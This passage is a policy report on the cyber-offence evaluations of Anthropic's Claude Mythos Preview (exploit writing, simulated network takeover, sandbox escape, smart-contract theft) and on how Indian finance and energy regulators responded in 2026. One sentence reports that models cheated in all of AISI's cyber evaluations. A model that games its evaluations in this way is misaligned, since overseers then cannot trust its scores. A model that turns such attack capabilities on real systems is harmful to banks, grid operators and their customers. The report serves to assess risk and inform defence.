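Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, ran most of the tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked Mythos to find a security flaw, and left it to work. If Mythos found one, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model filtered out trivial reports, and human specialists checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them to the software's developers.

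Many of the flaws in operating systems and browsers were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. For a bank, the low cost and the lack of skill required are probably more worrying than the age of any one flaw, because they mean more people could attack it.

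Outsiders could check little of this in April. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, and its team conceded that some of its claims were hard to verify. It published digital fingerprints of documents it promised to release later, which would at least show that the documents already existed. The claim of thousands of serious flaws was partly extrapolated. Contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic had sent them the flaws that looked most serious, so the unreviewed reports may be less reliable.

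In the most quoted comparison, the red team tested whether models could turn known flaws in the web browser Firefox into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos, had found the flaws in version 147, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

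Anthropic describes the test's design in its system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Mythos made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 groups of crashes, so 181 successes would be a rate of about 72%. But the test used only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, without the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two flaws. The figure of 181 is therefore a count of successful attempts, not of separate ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos still did better than the earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. In a separate case, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos combined four flaws in a browser and got past the sandbox.

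The scores on CyberGym, a public test, look less dramatic. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model reads a description of an old flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. With one try at each task, Mythos scored 0.83, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65. Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 0.74, which would nearly halve the gap if Mythos's score stayed the same. The test was also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

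The system card also summarised tests by outside partners that Anthropic did not name. Mythos completed a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. It failed to complete a simulation of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic wrote that the simulated networks lacked many defences that real ones often have.

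By 13 April, when the government formed AIGEG, officials could have read in these documents that Mythos was far better than its predecessor at writing exploits and could take over a weakly defended company network. They could also have read that it failed the one industrial test Anthropic reported. Anthropic was the only source for almost all of these findings.

### AISI's first evaluation and the news from Mozilla

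AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave officials a source outside Anthropic. *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, on the security news site Help Net Security, had covered the results by 14 April. AISI may have been one of the partners in Anthropic's system card, because the pattern of results in the two documents is so similar. If so, they describe some of the same tests and should not count as separate confirmations.

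AISI first tested Mythos on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. On the hardest level, meant for experts, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

These exercises test single skills, so AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker has to link many steps together. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The advance looks moderate when measured by average steps but larger when measured by completed attacks, because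 an attacker takes over the network only by reaching step 32.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. Mythos did not complete it, but AISI said this did not necessarily show that the model was weak against industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. The result is therefore inconclusive about the risk to energy systems such as the grid.

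On 21 April, around the time the Indian newspapers were quoting unnamed officials, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6 had found 22 earlier in the year, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* also noted. Mozilla worked with Anthropic and was not a neutral judge, but it had little reason to accept worthless reports because it had to fix the flaws itself. The two counts are only loosely comparable, since the searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model. Mozilla's later post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), credited "other AI models" as well as Mythos for the company's record number of fixes.

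### From a test network to a bank or power grid

AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, once someone had given it network access. Each part of that conclusion matters for judging the danger to a bank.

The attack in The Last Ones begins inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. Nobody defends the simulated network, and it lacks the security software that many companies use. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The RBI's 2016 framework requires continuous monitoring, so staff at a large bank might notice an intruder probing one machine after another and cut it off. AISI did not measure whether Mythos could avoid this, and wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack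 well-defended systems. The 3 successes in 10 attempts are therefore not an estimate of the chance of breaking into a bank.

The tests may also have understated the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker can try many institutions and needs only one with poor defences, and a monitoring rule does not guarantee that every bank follows it well. In AISI's range, the attacker already has a way in, which the zero-days that Anthropic reported could provide. The tests covered separate stages of an attack, and no published test covered Mythos's whole path from outside a defended organisation to the systems that move money.

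The tests are even weaker evidence about attacks on a power grid. In April, Mythos had not completed the only range with industrial equipment, and even a success there would have been against an undefended system. The Last Ones is informative about an attack on a power company's billing system, but not about one on its generators. The public tests therefore gave some indirect support to the unnamed official's example of financial services. The case for energy rested on the general point that power companies also run flawed software.

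*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, cited AISI's report on Mythos and argued that future tests should include active defenders. AISI had said that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but none of the posts listed on its blog up to the end of October 2026 has a title announcing results from one. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so models may have achieved some of their scores in ways the testers did not intend.

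### What testers found from May onwards

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, chance could easily account for the difference. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system. That result matters more for India because the April test was inconclusive, and this one gave evidence that Mythos could complete an attack on simulated industrial systems. The network was still undefended, and AISI again gave the model its initial access.

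The partners in Project Glasswing had received this stronger version on 7 April, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. So the model in use outside Anthropic was already more capable than the one in AISI's April report. An Indian official who feared for the grid in April would have been more justified than the public results suggested, but could have known this only through private information.

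AISI also measured the length of the tasks a model could complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it had estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% success was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both greatly exceeded that trend. Mythos completed all six of the AISI tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt and even with a small token budget, so the tasks were too short to find its limit. AISI warned that six tasks were few and that it could not tell whether progress had sped up.

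On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two harder benchmarks that university researchers had developed. ExploitBench contains 41 fixed flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. On 21 of them, Mythos achieved full code execution, the ability to run any program inside the engine. No other model did this in the standard set-up, though one did so twice with its own special software. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of programs. Within two hours per task, Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The main ExploitGym tests ran with some security protections switched off, but ExploitBench kept them on. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts for theirs.

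The same post reports the only one of these results that measures theft of money. In a simulation, Mythos exploited all 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) in a set and took funds worth $35 million. This is a financial danger to cryptocurrency holders, but the test did not measure any risk to banks' payment systems, which work differently.

### The charge of exaggeration

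Some critics thought Anthropic had overstated the danger, and The Decoder reports that they called the restrictions on access overblown or a publicity move. Their suspicion is understandable, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising its power. This matters for India because the alarm that Mint reported would have a weak basis if the critics were right.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's word. He argued that the company had given enough public demonstrations and that false claims would quickly backfire because so many large technology and security firms were cooperating. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic invented the results. It is less useful against the more serious charge that the results were real but other models could do much the same.

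The main example was GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as the first version of Mythos had, and solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time under the small token budget. No wave of cyberattacks followed OpenAI's wider release of the model, but that is weak evidence about what the underlying model can do. The UK institute and its US counterpart noted that public versions of closed US models have safeguards that testers turn off to measure the models' full ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

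On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It separated finding flaws from writing exploits, because an attacker needs both and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measured each model against the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% confidence intervals were wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos was much better at this task. It said others had seen the models as equals because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored too near the maximum to show a difference.

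The critics had a stronger case about Mythos's ability to find flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might also have found many of these flaws with that much spending. The startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier AI tools had.

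Epoch AI judged that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It found that Mythos's advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws mattered. The Decoder reported that separate tests by the security company XBOW also had mixed results. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, but a system based on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when given more time.

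Anthropic's alarm about exploits was therefore justified. The evidence on finding flaws supports Vinayak Godse's view that Mythos was only one model that could do this, so restricting access to it would not remove all the danger to Indian banks.

### How the ability has spread since

Anthropic improved on Mythos quickly. It released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Epoch AI reported that Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. It gives 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that this comparison is rough because each company's scores come from different tasks. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted, but sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

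Models with open weights are harder to control because anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run them privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that the best open-weight models AISI had tested were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Later that month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its planned release for download. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

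| Model | Weights | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Results public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Never | 16 | By 14 April |
| Mythos, early version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 | By 14 April |
| Mythos, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | — | May |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | — | By May |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Never | 11 | July |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 | July |

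Kimi K3, an open model, succeeded once about three months after Mythos, but its average of 17 steps was much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos's. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. Kimi K3 also achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, where the strongest models managed about 20. By then, however, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. These results are broadly consistent with Cheng and colleagues' prediction in May that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available within six to twelve months.

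Epoch AI's June list of tests includes work by AISI, US universities, AI companies and security firms, but none by an Indian body. In April, an Indian agency that wanted to check Anthropic's claims would have needed the company's permission to use Mythos. Since June, it could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and used it to test a weaker version of the threat on a copy of an Indian bank's network.

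## What regulators did in finance and energy

Finance officials in Washington began responding to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and officials in India followed. Between 23 April and the end of June, India's finance and IT ministers, CERT-In, the RBI and the securities regulator warned financial firms to prepare for AI-driven attacks. The authorities that protect the power grid had a similar reason to worry but appear to have published nothing that cites the model.

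### How the alarm reached India

On 7 April, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems. They invited only banks that regulators consider systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could spread through the financial system. The invitees included the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Jamie Dimon, whose bank, JPMorganChase, is a partner in Project Glasswing, could not attend.

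Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon at the time. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke on the record about the meeting and said there was "definitely a sense of urgency". The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks about Mythos on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

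Mythos came up again in mid-April at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in Washington. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, told the BBC that finance ministers there had discussed it extensively and that it deserved the attention of every finance minister, according to The American Bazaar (2026). He compared it to the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route put at risk by the conflict with Iran. Ministers knew the strait's location and size, he said, but Mythos was "the unknown, unknown". The article also reported that some people thought Anthropic was creating hype.

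These governments were mostly reacting to a single announcement. AISI was the only public body that had published its own tests, so the number of worried finance ministries is weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos was. Their concern does help explain why India's response began with banks. Finance ministers and central bankers discussed the model together within two weeks of its announcement, and there is no sign of a similar discussion among energy ministers.

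Bloomberg's story appeared on Friday 10 April, and MeitY issued the memoranda that created AIGEG and TPEC the following Monday. Indian officials could have known of the American alarm before the two bodies existed. This makes it slightly more plausible that Mythos hurried the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

### The meeting of 23 April

On 23 April, sixteen days after the American meeting, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the heads of Indian banks and officials from the RBI and MeitY, as Surabhi reported in *Mythos impact* (2026). Vaishnaw chaired the meeting with her. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026) adds that CERT-In and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's shared payment systems, also attended. Surabhi's sources said that the finance ministry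 and the RBI had already been assessing Mythos and that RBI officials had held their own consultations.

The state broadcaster gave the official account the next morning in News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). The purpose was to assess threats from recent AI models, in particular the chance that someone would use them to "weaponise software vulnerabilities". Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. She and the other officials gave the banks several instructions:

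- to set up, through the Indian Banks' Association, a joint way of responding quickly to such threats
- to hire the best available security professionals and specialised agencies
- to report suspicious activity to CERT-In and other authorities immediately
- to take pre-emptive steps to secure their systems, customer data and money
- to exchange intelligence about threats with CERT-In and other agencies in real time

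Banks already had to report incidents and monitor their systems. The joint response and real-time intelligence sharing seem to have been the newer measures. They help when an attacker tries the same exploit on one bank after another, because an early warning from the first victim gives the others time to fix the vulnerability. The official account doesn't mention an AI law or either of the new policy bodies.

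It also refers only to "the latest AI Model", without naming Mythos. Sitharaman named it soon afterwards, at the opening of a State Bank of India office in Pune. Outlook Business reported that she spoke of a new challenge "in the name of Mythos, about which not much is known", and said MeitY was in contact with technology companies and governments abroad. The State Bank's chairman, Challa Srinivasulu Setty, would lead the banks' joint work. A cabinet minister had now publicly said much the same about finance as Mint's unnamed official.

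Officials at the meeting also said that existing banking systems were secure for now, according to Outlook Business. They may have meant that no bank had reported a breach, or that they trusted the controls already in place. It is very unlikely that anyone had tested Indian banks against Mythos, because no Indian agency is known to have had the model in April.

Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026), a digest of the day's press, lists a report of unauthorised access to Mythos among the concerns behind the meeting, but does not say who gained access or what they did with the model. The reported access mattered because Anthropic's main safeguard was to limit who could use Mythos. If outsiders could get past that limit, Indian banks could not count on having months to prepare.

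The same digest lists the creation of AIGEG and TPEC under "Government Response", which would probably mislead a student preparing for the civil service exams into thinking that the bank meeting led to them. MeitY had issued both memoranda ten days before that meeting.

### Why one flaw can hurt many banks

In its April announcement, Anthropic gave no example of an attack on a bank's own systems. In the closest example, its security team used a browser flaw to let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as "the victim's bank", as Bloomberg noted. A customer who checks an account in one tab and opens a malicious page in another could expose the account details even if the bank's software had no flaws. The bank can't repair the browser or make its customers install the fix. The same flaw would affect every bank whose customers use that browser, all at the same time.

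India's banks also share payment systems. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which NPCI runs, lets people use a phone app to move money between accounts at different banks. When a customer pays a shopkeeper, UPI sends requests to the customer's bank to take the money out and to the shopkeeper's bank to put it in. If fifty small banks connect to UPI with software from the same supplier, and that software has a flaw, an attacker with one working exploit can try it on all fifty. NPCI could cut those banks off to contain the attack, but then their customers could not pay anyone through UPI, including shopkeepers whose own banks were safe.

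That case is invented, but it reflects a real worry about shared systems. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reported in May that officials feared Mythos could quickly find flaws in banking and UPI infrastructure. In June, the RBI's half-yearly financial stability report found that banks depended heavily on outside vendors for cybersecurity, according to Outlook Money (2026). A weakness at one vendor could therefore expose several of its clients.

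Old software makes the damage last longer. A bank's central accounting system may be decades old, and few people may still understand it. The bank has to test each patch before installing it, because a faulty one could stop payments just as an attack could. Sometimes the software's maker no longer provides patches. Once a flaw is public, attackers can work on an exploit for it, a task at which Mythos far outdid its predecessor in Anthropic's Firefox test. If such models cut that work from weeks to a night, a bank that needs a month to install a patch is exposed for almost the whole month.

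*The Making of a Mythos* (2026), from the Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, reached a similar conclusion about critical infrastructure in general. It recommended that India update, modernise or replace its old systems. The advice is sensible, but following it would take years, and Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos much sooner.

### What financial regulators required

Three days after the meeting, CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory on frontier AI. CERT-In warned that such models could find vulnerabilities, write exploits, scout targets and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). This description is close to AISI's findings on undefended networks.

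The RBI followed on 27 April with an advisory to commercial banks on "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats", and on 1 June it sent one to companies other than banks that run payment systems. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises the contents. Six of the advisory's nineteen parts deal with attacks from outside. They require banks to:

- reassess their exposure to AI-driven attacks periodically
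- design their systems on the assumption that an attacker is already inside
- find and repair flaws faster in critical and exposed systems
- watch for AI-driven attacks and rehearse their response
- prepare staff for deepfakes and other AI-assisted deception
- keep sensitive data out of public AI tools when using AI for security work

The assumption that an attacker is already inside fits AISI's simulated attack on a company, in which Mythos succeeded by moving from one machine to the next. A bank can hinder that movement by making each machine check every request, even one from a colleague's computer. The RBI also wanted an up-to-date list of the components in each program, which lets a bank learn within hours whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. When a bank has to postpone a repair, as it often must with old software, someone has to approve the exception and track it.

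The other thirteen parts are about the banks' own use of AI, including who is responsible for each system, what data it may access and how to switch to a fallback when it fails. Under this guidance, banks should treat an AI agent with access to their systems as a privileged user, with narrow permissions and a complete log of its actions. These measures would not stop an outsider from using Mythos to attack a payment server. The RBI had been working on rules for AI in finance since 2024, and it probably used the alarm over Mythos to issue guidance it had partly prepared.

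SEBI, which regulates the stock market, was more direct and put the words "like Mythos" in the title of its 5 May advisory, as its *Cyber Suraksha* portal shows. SEBI wrote that such AI tools had introduced "new dimensions of risks" for the firms it regulates, and it set up a task force to propose a strategy, according to Informist's *SEBI issues advisory on risks from AI tools* (2026). It told firms to check for vulnerabilities continuously, with AI tools where suitable. It also required stock exchanges and the depositories that hold investors' shares to make software suppliers assess and strengthen their products, ThePrint reported. SEBI was thus trying to get suppliers to fix flaws in shared software before dozens of brokers had to find them separately.

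In early June, the RBI required banks and other regulated firms to compare their defences with those needed against AI-driven attacks, list the gaps, and submit a plan with dates for closing them. The deadline was 30 June, according to IAPP. Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats* reported that each firm's board had to approve the assessment. Board approval matters because old systems are expensive to replace and the directors control the budget. The requirement was probably a follow-up to the advisories, since KPMG's summary of them doesn't mention it.

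On 5 June, with most of those assessments presumably still unfinished, Swaminathan Janakiraman, a deputy governor of the RBI, told reporters that the bank had issued the necessary advisories. "We remain fully prepared", he said of threats linked to Mythos, according to Asia Insurance Post. He probably could not have known this, because the RBI had given banks until the end of the month to identify gaps in their preparations, and he acknowledged that India was still waiting for details of how it would get to examine the model. Central bankers have good reasons to sound calm in public, so his confidence is weak evidence of how safe the banks were.

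The RBI's survey of financial institutions, published on 30 June, found that they had robust practices for testing their systems but ranked AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term cyber threat, according to Telangana Today's *AI-enabled cyber attacks biggest near-term challenge for banks, says RBI* (2026). The ranking measures opinion, and bankers who had spent two months reading warnings from the RBI, CERT-In and the finance minister would naturally put AI at the top.

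### From Mythos back to ordinary rules

By late summer, Mythos had largely disappeared from the RBI's public documents. The RBI's *Cybersecurity, Technology* (2026), a set of binding directions for commercial banks, came into force on 31 July. Its chapter on basic protections has 31 headings, including software fixes, outside suppliers, continuous surveillance and red-teaming, but none mentions AI. Every bank must have a security chief who does not report to the head of IT and has no business targets. Such rules would help against any competent attacker, whether or not the attacker uses an AI model. They could also do more than the April advisory to protect banks from Mythos, because banks must follow them.

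On 11 August, the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, devoted a whole speech to AI at an annual banking conference in Mumbai. Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*, called AI "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" and gave five reasons for banks to adopt it, from cheaper lending to better detection of fraud. He then listed seven risks:

- models that cannot explain their decisions
- bias against some borrowers
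- reliance by many banks on the same few models or vendors
- dependence on outside suppliers
- misuse of customers' data
- attacks on the AI systems themselves
- loss of human judgment and accountability

The cyber risk he described was that an attacker could corrupt a bank's own AI, for instance by tricking a fraud detector into approving a payment. He did not mention Mythos, or the danger that an attacker might use a frontier model to break into a bank. His point about shared models and vendors came closest to the April alarm. He said a vulnerability in that infrastructure "ceases to be one bank's problem and becomes a systemic one". The same reasoning applies to shared payment software, though he was talking about AI that banks buy.

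Malhotra's speech suggests that by August the RBI saw AI in banking mainly as a technology to adopt with care, as it had before April. The RBI had not necessarily stopped worrying about attacks, since Malhotra was speaking to bankers about adopting AI and his staff had addressed attacks in the advisories.

In October, CERT-In warned about the misuse of open-source AI agents against Indian systems. On 5 November, it warned of AI-driven attacks on banks, other financial companies and insurers by a group it called "Crafty Falcon". CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reports that the group used publicly available AI tools to automate break-ins "at machine speed" and that CERT-In described the threat as "active and ongoing". These attacks are much stronger evidence of danger to Indian finance than anything officials had in April. They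 also support Vinayak Godse's warning about other models, since the attackers did not need a restricted American one.

### India's contact with Anthropic

By 24 April, the government had approached Anthropic's leadership in the United States and involved the foreign ministry, according to a Vision IAS digest. Five days later, a second Vision IAS digest, *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), reported talks with the US government as well. India wanted Indian companies to have access to Mythos on equal terms, without favouring particular firms. Nasscom had separately asked Anthropic to let Indian companies into Project Glasswing.

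Mythos prompted both fear and demand for access. A bank that can run it on its own software may find a flaw before an attacker does, while a bank without it has to wait for someone else's warning. In May, the government was also pressing Anthropic to host its Claude models in India. Local hosting would let a bank examine its code without sending it abroad, but it would not stop an attacker who had obtained the model elsewhere.

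Anthropic had reasons to be helpful. Lakshmi (2026) reports in *Explained* that India accounted for 5.8% of the company's customer base in 2025 and that it had opened an office in Bengaluru. In April, Anthropic made Amlan Mohanty its head of policy and external affairs in India. He is apparently the same Amlan Mohanty who co-wrote the Carnegie India paper and sat on the committee that drafted India's light-touch Guidelines.

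The reports on access are hard to reconcile. In June, unnamed sources said that fewer than ten Indian government agencies and private firms had joined Project Glasswing, but did not identify them, according to Metro Vaartha. The same month, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not enforce the ban selectively, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks. On 13 July, S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said India was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities, according to the news agency IANS in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Perhaps a few Indian organisations had the older model while CERT-In had neither the older nor the newer one. The ban may also have interrupted access that officials had already agreed.

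In the meantime, CERT-In tested software in a "war room" using substitute models with about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. That figure means little without a stated measure, because a model's gap to Mythos depends on what is measured. On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 came much closer to Mythos in the average number of steps completed than in the number of full attacks completed. The substitutes could still find real flaws.

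CERT-In got access to Mythos in early November, seven months after the announcement. Sources at the IT ministry said CERT-In would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). It planned to start with limited data in an isolated environment. The caution is understandable, since a list of unrepaired flaws in Indian systems would be very valuable to an attacker. But by November CERT-In had missed most of the head start Anthropic meant to give defenders.

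### Who protects the power grid

A power company must protect two kinds of computer system. Its office systems handle bills, emails and customer records, much like a bank's, and an intruder can steal this data. Its control systems let operators read instruments and open or close switches at substations many kilometres away, so someone who broke into them might be able to cut off the electricity. CLAWS's *Cybersecurity and the Power Grid* (2025), a brief from an Indian military think tank, identifies these industrial controls as central to the grid's security.

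Several bodies share responsibility for protecting the power sector. The Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's technical adviser on power, issued cybersecurity guidelines in 2021. The Ministry of Power set up CSIRT-Power, a response team for the sector, at the CEA in April 2023 as an extension of CERT-In, according to SolarQuarter's *India Strengthens Power Sector Cybersecurity* (2025). Six specialised teams cover thermal power, hydropower, transmission, grid operation, renewable energy and distribution, according to Construction World's *Centre Strengthens Cybersecurity Framework Across India's Power Sector*. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) also has duties in the power sector, as it does in other critical sectors.

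In 2024, the Ministry of Power conceded that the specialised teams lacked the legal mandate, resources and skilled staff to handle incidents effectively, and gave this as a reason for creating CSIRT-Power. By March that year, 30 of the 35 state centres that balance supply and demand on the grid had undergone a security audit in the previous five years, according to a government release on Publicnow (2024). An audit that may be five years old offers little assurance against a model that finds new flaws overnight.

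Evidence of past intrusions is thin and disputed. The best-known case is a 2020 blackout in Mumbai. 63SATS sells security services, and its page *CSIRT-Power* calls the blackout a suspected cyberattack, citing reports of foreign malware in the grid's control centres. The Ministry of Power's *Protection of Power Grid from Cyber Attack* (2021) records that twelve members of the lower house asked in March 2021 whether the ministry had studied the grid's weaknesses. The 2024 release said nobody had reported a cyber incident affecting the grid's operations. Both accounts could be partly true if malware reached the control centres but something else caused the blackout.

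Renewable Watch's *From Risk to Readiness* (2025) cites a count by the security companies Seqrite and Quick Heal of more than 15,000 malware detections on over 2,000 devices in the power sector. A detection means that a scanner caught something, which may have been an infected email attachment on an office laptop. The count shows that the sector has ordinary security problems, but it doesn't measure how close anyone came to the control systems.

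### Parliament's report and the new power rules

Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology was already looking at AI in the power sector before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), reached both houses on 30 March, eight days before the announcement. It has separate sections on the Ministry of Power, whose officials gave evidence on 26 June 2025, and the Ministry of New and Renewable Energy. The report is therefore not evidence that Mythos drew the committee's attention to the sector.

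The opening chapter also indicates MeitY's priorities at the time. When the committee asked which sectors AI would affect most, the ministry listed agriculture, health, education, cities and transport, but not energy. It described AI in finance as a way to detect fraud, assess credit and widen access to banking. The government had set aside about 20 crore rupees (200 million), or 0.2% of the budget for its five-year AI programme, for safe and trusted AI.

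New cybersecurity regulations for the power sector followed in 2026. KPMG's *What the CEA's 2026 cyber security regulations mean for the power sector* (2026), first published on 31 August, calls them a "watershed moment" and attributes the sector's growing exposure to digitalisation, renewable energy, smart-grid technology and closer links between operating systems. The CEA was already finalising a draft in December 2025, so the plan for these rules predates Mythos. Mythos could have sped up the last stage, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

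The only step on energy with a reported link to Mythos came in late April, when the government instructed CERT-In, NCIIPC and the financial sector to secure critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecom networks, according to Vision IAS's digest of 29 April. None of the three runs or regulates a power grid. The instruction confirms that someone in government connected Mythos with electricity, as Mint's second official had, but it doesn't show what any power company had to do differently.

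The Ministry of Power, the CEA and CSIRT-Power do not appear to have published any advisory that cites Mythos. They may have warned companies privately, which would be normal for security matters. Vision IAS's earlier digest mentions that security officers in critical sectors, including banking, had received warnings about the model, and power companies were probably among them. Even so, the power sector has no known equivalent of the circulars and advisories in which SEBI and the RBI set out their demands.

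In public that autumn, power officials mostly presented AI as a tool. In October, ministers promoted it for managing the grid, predicting outages and planning maintenance, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance* (2026). Days later, the CEA published a five-year plan for electricity distributors to adopt smart meters and AI-based systems. The plan aims to strengthen cybersecurity, reduce losses and make supply more reliable, according to Business Standard's *Power ministry launches framework for digitalisation of distribution sector* (2026). More connected meters and software would also give attackers more ways in.

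### Finance and energy compared
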